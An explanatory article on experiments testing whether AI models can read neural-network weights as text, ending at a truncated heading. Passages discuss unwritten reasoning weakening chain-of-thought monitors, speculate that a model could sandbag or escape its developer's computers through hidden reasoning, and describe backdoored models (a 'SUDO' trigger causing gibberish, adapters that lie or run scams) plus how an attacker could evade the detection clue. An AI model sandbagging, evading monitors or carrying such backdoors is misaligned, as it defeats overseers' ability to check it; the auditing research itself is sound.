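Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra's full reasoning about the game networks with Qwen's. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, and the MIT logs contain only summaries. The evidence supports the claim that Astra did the sums without Python, but not Goedecke's claim that it did them "in its head", because it may have written out some of the arithmetic in the hidden reasoning.

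One proposed reason for Astra's shorter notes is its design. A language model passes each token through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights. A calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later block, so the number of blocks limits how many steps the model can take in a row before it writes a token. Each new token then goes into the first block, which lets the model continue from what it has written.

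In recurrent depth, or looping, a model runs its intermediate results through the same blocks again before producing a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 blocks twice. It stores the weights of only 22 blocks but has the depth of a 44-block model and needs about as much computation as one.

The claim that Astra works this way comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published about two days before the model's release. According to the article, a new technique had improved Astra and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI had not confirmed the looping when Raschka wrote about it, but he considered it highly likely. He was less convinced that it hides anything. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it would write shorter notes anyway. OpenAI's chief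 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Extra depth doesn't obviously help with the game networks. The 500 norms don't depend on one another, so a model can estimate many of them in parallel. Only a few steps have to happen in order: judging the sizes, placing them on the board and recognising the shape. Qwen also worked out three of the games by writing at length, so the task doesn't require Astra's design, which isn't yet known.

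### A playing card as a list of numbers

Eam and Skye wanted to know how Astra had drawn the Pac-Man maze, so they tested whether it could recognise a picture from numbers alone. A model that accepts images normally receives them through an encoder, which converts the picture into a form the rest of the model can use. Eam and Skye bypassed the encoder by turning a picture into text.

The picture was a jack of spades, 100 pixels wide and 150 high. They wrote out the red, green and blue values of every pixel as a list of 45,000 numbers. They removed the part of the file that gives the width and height, and they did not mention playing cards. Astra could use tools only to open the file. It recognised the contents as image data, and when they asked what the image might be, it suggested a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades".

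A width of 100 is easy to guess, so they squeezed the card to 94 pixels and tried again. Astra gave the same answer.

Without the width, a reader doesn't know where one row of pixels ends and the next begins. The list contains clues to the width, because a pixel usually resembles the one directly above it. In the first version, similar values therefore tend to recur every 300 numbers. But Astra may not have needed the width to spot a court card. A court card looks the same upside down, and turning a picture upside down reverses the order of its pixels, so the list reads much the same forwards and backwards, whatever the width. Astra did describe a central design that repeats upside down.

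Naming the exact card is weaker evidence. Astra also reported black markings in the corners, and a deck has six black court cards, so a guess at that point would be right one time in six. The second trial used the same card, so any general preference for the jack of spades would have produced the same answer twice. Astra was also more confident that it had a playing card than about the rank and suit. Still, getting from 45,000 unlabelled numbers to a court card is remarkable. It is harder than the games in that their prompt explains the layout, but easier in that each number is already a brightness, while a square on a game map depends on 32 weights.

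Eam and Skye conclude that Astra can do quite a lot of decoding and visualising without tools. They worry that models like it can do a substantial amount of hard-to-monitor computation in their forward passes. Astra's success without tools does not prove this by itself, because a model can also work through the problem in hidden reasoning text, which a test of unwritten reasoning has to rule out.

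### Answers with no written reasoning

Subramani ruled it out by telling Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer at once, and checking that the usage report for every reply showed zero reasoning tokens. The 24 prompts included puzzles, such as a cipher that neither model could decode, and questions that require several facts in sequence. To answer one of these questions, a model has to get from a river to the capital city farthest downstream on it, then to the inventor the city's airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the chain longer or shorter by changing the starting point.

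| The question starts from | Astra correct | Sol correct | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Its accuracy in the table also falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if the model were taking the steps one after another and sometimes getting one wrong. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and the tasks as unrealistic.

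*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to estimate how long a task a model can complete without a written chain of thought, measured by the time people need for it. Its result agrees with the 30 minutes that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found for mathematics. Subramani gives two to three minutes for earlier models. The group behind the estimate had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

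Subramani suspects looping is responsible. Each pass through the blocks gives the model another chance to look up a fact and can carry forward far more information than fits in one written token. But better training could produce much of the same improvement. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models do more without writing when their base models predict text better, and adds that looping can increase the effect. OpenAI likewise found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), that better prediction and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Looping is probably part of the explanation for Astra, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part.

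### Why unwritten reasoning worries people

Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitoring system typically reviews both an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. Reviewing the text can't detect reasoning that is never written down. The institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

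The decline seems modest so far for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows a small drop from Sol. Raschka says this drop is mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They fear that other companies will copy looping and extend it until no one can follow a model's reasoning at all.

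How much this matters depends on how many unwritten steps a harmful act would take. Subramani guesses that a model could deliberately do badly on a test in a simple way with three or fewer. Doing so undetectably while people are looking for it would take more, and escaping from its developer's computers would take a great many.

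## Did the models read the weights or guess from familiar clues?

A model could name a game correctly without learning anything from the weights. Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man are famous video games, so they are natural guesses. The prompt's labels for the input channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects", suggest an arcade game. The sizes of a network's layers can reveal what kind of task it performs. A model could also have memorized the answers if these networks were in its training data.

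### What Willison's three runs rule out

None of this explains why Qwen gave three different answers, because Willison's prompts differed only in the weights. The labels, the network's shape and the famous games Qwen could guess from were the same each time. Qwen can't have remembered the answers, because it came out before the MIT group published the networks. It must have got the three correct names from the weights or by luck.

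Suppose a model ignores the weights and answers each prompt separately, with probabilities p, q and r of answering Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. It gets all three right with probability p × q × r. The three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the product is largest when each is 1/3, which gives 1/27, or about 4%. Favouring a famous game lowers the chance of guessing all three, because that answer is right for only one prompt. A model that answers Breakout 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time would get all three right in only 0.8% of attempts.

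The prompt contains no list of games, and Qwen answered in three separate runs, so it had no record of the titles it had already used. A guesser with the three titles and that record would have better odds, because it could use each title once. There are six ways to assign three titles to three prompts, so it would match all three one time in six, which is too often to rule out luck.

One weakness in this argument is that Willison tried the other games only after Pac-Man worked, and he might not have blogged about a failure. If a few dozen people tried small models that week, it wouldn't be surprising for one of them to have a lucky streak. Luck is a less likely explanation for the details in the answers. For example, Astra drew the Pac-Man maze, and the title alone doesn't determine where the walls are in one simplified version. That drawing prompted Eam and Skye to run their playing-card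 test.

The familiar clues still make the task much smaller. If they leave ten plausible games, choosing among them takes log₂10, or about 3.3, bits, which three or four yes-or-no questions can supply. For example, asking whether the agent keeps to one row, whether it keeps to one column, and whether the moving objects follow corridors is enough to separate Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man. So Qwen could have needed the weights to answer but read very little of the network.

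### Networks without labelled channels

Kundu's version of the experiment removes the labels. The networks play Atari 2600 games, and their input is the console's memory, a row of bytes whose meaning changes from game to game. Kundu told Claude Opus 5.5 that the network had been trained with PPO on an Atari game, described the input and the 18 possible actions, and asked which game it was. The prompt listed no candidate games and allowed Claude to answer that the weights were untrained.

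Claude could see which bytes had large weights, but to name the game it also had to know what each game stores in those bytes. In 18 of 30 responses it explicitly cited a known memory layout, and it succeeded on Pong and Breakout by matching the rows with large weights to addresses it remembered. Kundu counts finding the important bytes as weight reading and naming them as recall. The same division applies to the MIT games, except that their prompt supplies part of what Claude had to remember.

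Kundu also checked whether Claude tended to default to one answer. Its most common answer was Breakout, in 9 of 28 runs on trained networks, which was below the threshold of 14 that Kundu had set for a default guess. Claude also recognised an untrained network, which it couldn't have done from knowledge of famous games. It identified the network because the weights still had their starting scale and the biases were all exactly zero.

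### Ahmed's image networks

Ahmed, at BRAC University in Dhaka, tested the sceptical explanation more directly, also with Claude Opus 5.5. The networks in this test classify small colour images. They are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over an image to detect patterns wherever they occur. Each has about 125,000 weights, seven times as many as a game network, arranged in three layers of filters, followed by a hidden layer that combines their results and an output layer with one score per class.

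This design removes the link between numbers and known positions that makes the game networks easy to read. In a game network, about 93% of the numbers are in the first layer, and each belongs to a known square. In Ahmed's standard network, the first layer has only 448 of the 127,318 numbers, about 0.4%, and none belongs to a fixed place in the image because the filters move across it.

Ahmed trained three versions. Model 1 has conventional layer sizes, such as 16, 32 and 64 filters. Model 2 has unusual sizes, and the third model, called Random, has sizes chosen by a random search. Claude received every weight as text, rounded to three decimals, in a fresh session with no tools. The prompt gave the layer shapes and described the input as red, green and blue channels. It left out the dataset and class names, and the details of how Ahmed prepared the images and trained the network.

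In the first set of runs, Ahmed asked which dataset the network had trained on. The answers for the unaltered networks were:

| Dataset | Images | Networks' own accuracy | Claude's answers, with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 82% | CIFAR-10 (90%), CIFAR-10 (92%) |
| KMNIST | Handwritten Japanese characters, 10 classes | 98% | MNIST (80%), MNIST (85%) |
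| Cats vs Dogs | Pet photos, 2 classes | 88% | CIFAKE (30%), Cats vs Dogs (35%) |
| Fast food | Photos of food, 10 classes | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 (45%), CIFAR-10 (50%), CIFAR-10 (60%) |

Claude named the right dataset for three of nine networks, including one guess at 35% confidence. CIFAR-10 is a standard machine learning test set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, which matches the input and output sizes of the fast-food networks. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is far more famous than KMNIST. CIFAKE has two classes, real photos and AI-generated ones, so it matches the shape of the Cats vs Dogs networks.

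The errors fit a model that guesses a famous dataset of the right shape when it's unsure, but shape can't be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-10 and KMNIST networks had the same shape, and Claude received the same wording for both, yet it answered CIFAR-10 for the first and MNIST for the second. It must have used the weights to tell that KMNIST wasn't a set of colour photos.

### Good arithmetic, borrowed meanings

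The most impressive part of the study is how Claude reached that conclusion. KMNIST images are grey, so Ahmed copied each picture into all three colour channels. The three weights that a filter applies to the same pixel position therefore receive identical updates during training, and the gaps between them never change. PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, starts each of these weights at a random value between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or about ±0.192, so the gaps can be at most 0.385 before and after training. Claude found no gap above that limit and ruled out colour images.

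The conclusion was right, but Claude gave the evidence too much weight. When Ahmed trained Models 1 and 2 on colour photos of fast food, their gaps also stayed below 0.385 because their first layers had barely changed from their starting values.

Claude also worked out that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. These networks keep a running average of the spread of their internal values, which starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³, or 0.729, of the starting value remains, and Claude found values close to that. In the 12 sessions Ahmed tallied, 162 of the 164 items Claude quoted from the weights matched the file.

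Claude made its errors when it interpreted the numbers. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it noticed that the output weights divide the ten classes into two groups, {0, 1, 8, 9} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, which are the vehicles and the animals in the dataset's standard order. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Claude found the groups in their new positions but still concluded that they matched the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse, for example.

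A reader who had traced a truck's features from the pixels to the output would not need the standard order of the outputs. Claude made a similar distinction in another session, on a CIFAR-10 network with its outputs in the standard order: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

Ahmed also scrambled the values within each layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude again answered CIFAR-10, with its confidence down to 45%, and correctly reported that the vehicle and animal groups had disappeared. It attributed the guess partly to CIFAR-10 being the most common dataset. It did not detect that the weights had been scrambled, and still cited them as evidence of natural colour images.

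For a second set of runs, Ahmed rewrote the prompt so that it no longer encouraged the models to name a famous dataset. He instead asked what the images showed and what each output stood for. These runs included SAT-6, a collection of satellite photos in six land-cover classes.

| Network | Own accuracy | Claude's description | Classes in the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Model 1 | 82.36% | Correct | 10 of 10 |
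| CIFAR-10, Random | 83.95% | Correct | 10 of 10 |
| KMNIST, Model 1 | 97.84% | Grey strokes, taken for digits | 0 of 10 |
| KMNIST, Random | 97.95% | No answer | No answer |
| SAT-6, Model 2 | 99.57% | Photos of animals | 0 of 6 |
| SAT-6, Model 2 after three updates | 36.01% | Outdoor scenes, "only a guess" | 0 of 6 |
| SAT-6, Model 1, lightly trained | 63.36% | Declined to answer | 0 of 6 |

The two perfect scores look much less impressive after the renumbering test. Once Claude had recognised CIFAR-10, it could have named all ten classes from their standard order.

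With SAT-6, by contrast, Claude had nothing suitable to recall. It found a filter pattern that responded to dark green and correctly worked out that the pattern favoured output 4, which is trees. But it called that output "frog", as if the network were classifying CIFAR-10 animals, and gave its answer for the image type 70% confidence.

### How far Ahmed's conclusion reaches

Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with knowledge of familiar datasets and recognises the signs of a training setup it knows. There is no evidence that it traces how a signal passes through the network. Claude's own accounts support this, since it wrote that it had read the first and last layers closely and sampled the middle, in one case following only 7 of 77 channels. Sampling also misled it about a Cats vs Dogs network. From 10 of the 78 hidden units, Claude reported that the evidence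 was strongest in the top row of the image and took this as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence peaks in the second row.

The renumbering test ran only once, but the evidence that the class names came from memory is strong, because Claude got nine pairs wrong in the exact pattern that the standard order predicts, which is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that Claude cannot trace a network is weaker, because Ahmed never gave it an input and asked for the output. Ahmed also acknowledges that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Most conditions had only one run. An AI system assigned the scores under rules that Ahmed had mostly written in advance, and there was no second marker.

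### Twelve out of twelve on the games

In a three-day sprint that began the day after the MIT post, Goworek and colleagues tested Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with the same prompts Willison used. They gave each model the four game networks three times each, and both models named the game in all 12 runs. On the three networks that draw shapes, Astra was right in 9 of 9 runs and Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9.

They then shuffled the weights within each layer and asked again. The labels, the grid, the shape of the network and the set of values in each layer stayed the same. The shuffle removed only the link between each weight and its square on the board. Both models fell to chance. If they had guessed the names from fame or labels, their scores would not have fallen, so this is the clearest evidence that the models were reading the weights.

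The group also tested an earlier model that did guess. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. A model that does this will be right whenever the network happens to play Freeway, even if it has learned nothing from the weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 named 28 of 29 correctly.

Qwen falls between these extremes. It was right in 50 of 132 runs with the real weights and in 17 of 116 with shuffled ones. It therefore does get some information from the weights, but much less reliably than Willison's three successes suggested.

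### Where the reading stops

Goworek and colleagues argue that the models mostly read the input layer. The researchers' heatmaps show the same patterns as Goedecke's, and shuffling erases those patterns. The maps also show Freeway's chicken in a vertical band up the middle of the board, with a row of rewards along the top.

The group trained networks on three more games to find out what a model can do when no famous game fits. They used the original grid, channels and prompt, and asked Astra about each network three times.

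- In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it with the action that does nothing in the other games.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it.
- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire at targets above and below.

In all nine runs, Astra identified the game as Whac-A-Mole and recovered its layout of nine holes in a three-by-three grid. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. This is stronger evidence that Astra read the weights than naming the game correctly, because knowing Whac-A-Mole would not reveal which holes that network did not use.

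It did much worse on the rules. It wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, and it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. It called the asteroid game "Frogger" in all three runs, although its description of moving down past hazards to a target was almost exactly right. It had also given Freeway that name in the MIT experiment. A familiar name can therefore accompany an accurate description, much as "frog" did with Claude's green filter.

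In one of three runs on the shooting game, Astra's answer went beyond the map. Astra identified that the player never leaves its row, yet "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights. It inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, and suggested with 64% confidence that they fire at targets. This required connecting the input layer with the weights for the actions. Astra didn't make this inference in the other two runs, so it can sometimes use the later layers but doesn't do so reliably.

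### Why Claude succeeded in one study and struggled in the other

Claude Opus 5.5 identified every game in Goworek and colleagues' study, but only three of nine datasets in Ahmed's. Both studies tested the same model, so the difference in results most likely comes from the networks and the prompts. The game networks have a labelled map in the first layer. Ahmed's networks have no such map, and their classes have no labels.

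Ahmed's findings mostly agree with those of Goworek and colleagues where their tests overlap. Both found that the models extract real information, mainly from the edges of the network, and then use prior knowledge to name it. Neither found reliable evidence that a model follows a computation through the middle of the network. Ahmed also found that a model can get the arithmetic right but the name wrong, and Goworek and colleagues found that a model can give a good description with the wrong name. To test deeper reading, Goworek and colleagues checked whether the models understood a game's rules, while Ahmed checked whether they identified the visual meaning of each output.

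Their shuffled-weight controls appear to conflict, because Claude still answered "CIFAR-10" for Ahmed's scrambled network. The results differ because Ahmed scrambled only one network, and the correct answer happened to be Claude's default guess. Goworek and colleagues scrambled networks for four games, so no single default guess could be right for all of them. Willison's test has the same advantage because it used the same wording for several networks.

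### How much can a few correct answers show?

Maier counts the naming experiments among the MIT results that rest on a handful of answers rather than thousands of trials: "That is four and three correct answers." Maier makes a related point about a later MIT experiment, in which Astra chose correctly between two models three times. Guessing would produce that result one time in eight.

The small number of games leaves the success rate very uncertain, but it doesn't undermine the claim that Astra used the weights, because guessing is much less likely to succeed when the prompt offers no options. A model that is right 47% of the time would get four out of four about once in 20 attempts. To get 12 out of 12 that often, a model would have to be right 78% of the time, so the replication is much stronger evidence that Astra and Opus 5.5 are reliable on these prompts.

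More runs on the same four networks can't show how the models would do on others. PPO starts from random weights, so a second Pong network might have a messier map than the first. For example, Astra found the six holes in the less-trained Whac-A-Mole network but called the game a treasure hunt.

### The controls that Willison's test lacked

These checks would separate the remaining explanations for Qwen's answers:

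| Control | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Repeat each prompt many times | How often Qwen is right |
| Leave out all the weights | Which games Qwen guesses from the wording and labels alone |
| Shuffle the weights | Whether their arrangement matters to the answer |
| Use an untrained network | Whether Qwen can recognise that there is no game to find |
| Remove or swap the channel labels | How much of the answer depends on them |
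| Turn the board upside down | Whether the layout comes from the weights or from memory of the game |
| Train networks on new games | Whether Qwen can describe a layout that has no famous name |
| Shuffle only the later layers | Whether Qwen uses anything beyond the input layer |
| Rewrite the network without changing its behaviour | Whether the answer depends on accidents of the file |

Goworek and colleagues have supplied the repeats, the shuffle and the new games. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment with one condition that withholds every weight value, and lists follow-up studies that rewrite a network while preserving its behaviour. Some reorder the hidden units or flip their signs. Neither change affects the first-layer norms, so a model could pass both tests by reading only the heatmap.

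Rescaling is a harder test. If a unit turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, someone could multiply its incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the network's behavior. But the enlarged weights would dominate the norms for all 500 inputs, so the map would mostly show what that one unit responds to. A reader who relied on large values in the first layer could easily misread the game, unless they followed the unit into the next layer and saw that its small outgoing weights cancel the change.

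Reordering the lines in the prompt and swapping the "up" and "down" outputs would be enough to turn the board upside down. In Breakout, the paddle would then be in the top row and the bricks at the bottom. If Qwen still described a paddle on the bottom row, that part of its answer would have come from its memory of Breakout.

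## Can weight reading reveal what a language model does?

The networks that Astra, Claude and Qwen read as printed text are tiny compared with a language model. A game network has 17,253 weights, and the largest of Ahmed's image networks has 127,318. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small language model that Astra made better at mathematics in the last MIT experiment, has 800 million weights.

### Four billion tokens

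If each weight takes five tokens, slightly more than the 4.63 that Kundu measured for Claude, a game network takes about 86,000 tokens and Qwen3.5-0.8B takes 4 billion. According to Willison, Qwen 3.8 27B can hold at most 262,144 tokens in its context window, so the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B would fill that window about 15,000 times.

Five tokens per weight is an assumption, because Willison doesn't give his prompt lengths in tokens. In his Pac-Man run, the prompt and 43,506 reasoning tokens had to fit in the context window together, so the prompt used at most 12.7 tokens per weight. Even at one token per weight, Qwen3.5-0.8B would be 3,000 times too large for the window.

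At five tokens per weight, with the same room left for reasoning, Qwen 3.8 27B could read a whole network of up to about 44,000 weights, two and a half times as many as a game network has. To study a larger network, a model has to read only part of the file or use code, which can process the weights without printing them.

### Why a vocabulary is harder to read than a board

A language model's first layer is a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Each row holds the weights that leave one input, as in the first layer of a game network, and that input is active when its token appears in the text. A reader who knows the vocabulary could calculate a norm for every token, as Goedecke did for every square.

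The result wouldn't form a picture, though. A line of large norms can show a paddle because the squares are next to each other on the board, but tokens with consecutive numbers may have nothing in common. Breakout's paddle also stays in one row, while training text uses nearly the whole vocabulary, so the map would have few blank areas to give it an outline. More importantly, a language model's inputs don't reveal its task. An honest model and one that flatters its users receive the same words and differ mainly in what their later layers do with them.

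*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why those layers are hard to read directly. A single unit often takes part in several unrelated calculations, depending on the context. Researchers can try to separate a model's activity into cleaner components, called features, but the model has to pass more features between its layers than it has dimensions to carry. The features therefore overlap, which creates interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, two features that never occur together in real text can have a large weight between them.

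Looking for large values, which worked for Pac-Man, is therefore less reliable in a language model, where a large connection may do nothing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the researchers had found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens, but they had to run the model to find them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) are more optimistic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each unit adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Language-model weights may therefore be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. But Shone and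 Dunlap used a special tool to interpret the outputs and tested their conclusions by switching units off in a running model, and a reader with only a printout can't do either.

### Experiment 3: which language did the model learn?

In the third MIT experiment, Astra studied three small language models that process text one character at a time. Each has 7.2 million weights, which would take up about 36 million tokens if printed. Astra could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run the models. The MIT group had also removed the input and output layers, the only parts where each weight belongs to a known character.

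Astra had to say which of three candidate languages each model had learned. Maier counts six correct answers in six attempts, while Honnibal counts three out of three. The two figures agree if Astra examined each model twice and Honnibal counted models instead of attempts. Random guessing would get all three models right one time in 27, and six independent answers right one time in 729. Two attempts on the same model aren't independent, so the smaller count is safer to use.

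Astra's stated confidence was between 48% and 62%, compared with 33% for a pure guess. At those levels, six independent answers would all be right between 1% and 6% of the time. Either Astra's evidence was better than its stated confidence implied, or it was somewhat lucky. The middle layers were much less informative to Astra than the game networks, where its confidence in Breakout was 99%.

### How to find a copying head

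Astra's other task in this experiment was to find the copying heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier text to the current position. A copying head uses that information to repeat something from the earlier text. If a text has mentioned "Baker Street" and the latest word is "Baker", a copying head makes "Street" more likely to come next.

The best-known kind is the induction head, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found only in models with at least two attention layers. The extra layer is necessary because the trick takes two heads:

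1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Street" now carries a record of "Baker".
2. A head in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches the current token. When the current token is "Baker", it finds "Street" and copies it forward as a prediction.

This arrangement leaves a trace in the weights. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a position inside the model. Two matrices, each a product of the head's weights, describe what a head does. One, W_QK, determines where the head looks: its score for looking from position i to position j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. The other, W_OV, determines what it brings back, which is W_OV xⱼ. For the trick to work, the later head's W_QK has to respond to whatever the earlier head's W_OV writes. A reader can therefore multiply the two and calculate

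C = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, as in the first-layer norm. A pair of heads with an unusually large C is a good candidate.

The calculation doesn't require running the model or knowing which input stands for which letter. Rotating the model's internal coordinates doesn't change C. Removing the input and output layers therefore made the language hard to identify but left the evidence for copying heads intact.

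The heads that Astra picked matched the ones the researchers had measured in all three models, with no false positives. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment because it has an objective answer key. Astra found the heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method from Elhage and colleagues that the MIT group had not mentioned to it. Maier points out that using a published human technique fits poorly with the claim that Astra goes well beyond what people would be expected to do. The result does show that Astra could choose a suitable method for an unfamiliar file and apply it without mistakes.

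Marasini and colleagues include a similar search for induction heads among the ten reading tasks in their benchmark. Agents may analyse weights with numerical code but may not run the network. The researchers also rotate and reorder the networks' internal coordinates so that an agent can't rely on positions it remembers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 on the reading tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. In one task, agents must identify which concept a model learned from a round of extra training, which is close to what a safety auditor would need to do. The averages combine this task with easier ones, such as naming the environment in which a small network trained, so they don't show how well the agents did on it.

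Copying heads are also common in language models. Finding them helps explain how a model handles repeated text but reveals little about how that model differs from others.

### Experiment 7: which model flatters its users?

The seventh experiment involved such a difference. Astra received two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, and had to say which one was sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Astra could again use Python but couldn't run the models. It failed in all four attempts.

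The MIT group then relaxed the rules by letting Astra choose up to 16 texts, have the models process them, and see the attention patterns, which show how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. Astra still couldn't see what the models wrote. It chose correctly in all three pairs.

Guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight, so those successes are weak evidence by themselves. The four failures are not much stronger evidence. If each was a wrong choice between two models, guessing would produce four in a row one time in 16.

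The difference between the two conditions is more informative. If exactly three of the seven attempts were going to succeed regardless of what Astra was allowed to see, the chance that all three would fall in the second condition is 1 in 35. This calculation assumes that the seven attempts were interchangeable, which they may not have been, but it suggests that the attention patterns helped.

Sycophancy is plausibly easier to find by running a model than by reading its weights, because it is a response to something in the text, such as a user's opinion. Someone who can run the model can give it one text with an opinion and one without, and look for heads that react differently. With only the weights, they would have to work out which of the model's many connections an opinion would activate. Astra succeeded after it gained a limited way to run the models, so its success doesn't count as weight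 reading.

### Looking for poisoned models

A safety auditor would want to know whether a model has been sabotaged. The MIT group suggested that agents might find hidden problems in a model without running it, but didn't test the idea. Goworek and colleagues tested it under stricter rules than those of Experiments 3 and 7. The auditing model could open and write files but had no Python or other tools, so it had to read the weights as text.

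The experiment involved training 190-million-weight versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. The poisoned versions had learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword, the trigger, appeared in the text. One version saw poisoned examples scattered throughout its training, and the other was the clean model with some extra training on poisoned examples. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one, and was told that one of the two was poisoned.

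A harder set of tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. The researchers trained four for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two were harmless. One made the model talk as if to a child, and the other made it gloomy and reluctantly helpful. The remaining two were malicious and made it lie constantly or run a scam. Astra received the original model and a pair of adapters, and had to identify the malicious one. In a further test, the malicious adapter contained a backdoor that made the model insert harmful links or refuse all requests when a trigger appeared.

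Every test was a choice between two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as Astra.

| What Astra had to find | Correct choices | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Olmo model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
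| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Goworek and colleagues accept the first and third results as evidence of real ability. They say seven out of ten is not good evidence of doing better than chance, and the backdoor results are indistinguishable from chance. The easiest task doesn't require a frontier model, since Qwen 3.8 27B usually got it right too.

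Astra can't have read most of the weights it was given. At five tokens per weight, two Olmo models come to 1.9 billion tokens. The group reports about 10 million input tokens for the Qwen runs that reached the 300-turn limit, enough for 2 million weights, or half a percent of the total. The true share was probably lower, because an agent's earlier reading usually counts as input again at each turn. An auditor working this way has to choose which parts of the file to open and can easily miss a problem elsewhere.

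### What gave the poisoned model away

Astra relied on the same clue in all ten successful runs. Olmo's vocabulary includes special tokens that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. The input weights for several of these tokens still looked like random starting values in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned model.

The same effect makes the Pac-Man maze visible in the weights: inputs that go unused in training keep their starting weights. The attack's gibberish was a random mixture of tokens from the whole vocabulary, including the special ones, so training on it made those tokens active inputs. A language model's first layer has no board to map, but its weights still show which tokens the training text contained.

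Astra found the record but misidentified the special tokens as the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish. The actual trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The tokenizer probably splits that into common fragments. If so, the fragments would have had plenty of training in the clean model too, and the trigger would leave no such trace.

An attacker could therefore easily defeat the method by making the gibberish out of ordinary words, which would leave the special tokens untouched. Astra's ten successes out of ten show that it finds this clue reliably, but not that it would find another kind of poisoning, or even the same kind with different tokens.

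The signal was much fainter in the model poisoned at the end, which began as a copy of the clean model and changed only slightly across all its weights during the extra training. Astra recognised that the two models were related but could rarely tell which came later. It mostly cited the output weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. The real attack makes the model write gibberish, so Astra's explanation was wrong even when it chose correctly.

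With the adapters, Astra tended to describe which layers had changed most. It never detected that one adapter made the base model lie or that another made the base model run a scam. In 64 runs on the backdoored adapters, Astra never identified a trigger or its effect.

The score of 23 out of 32 also comes from only four possible pairs, each matching one of two malicious adapters with one of two harmless ones, so Astra must have been tested on the same pairs many times. If it could always spot one of the malicious adapters, perhaps because of some accident of training, and had to guess about the other, it would get 16 of 16 right for the first and about 8 of 16 for the second, a total of about 24. The result could therefore reflect something odd about one adapter and have little to do with malice.

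### False alarms

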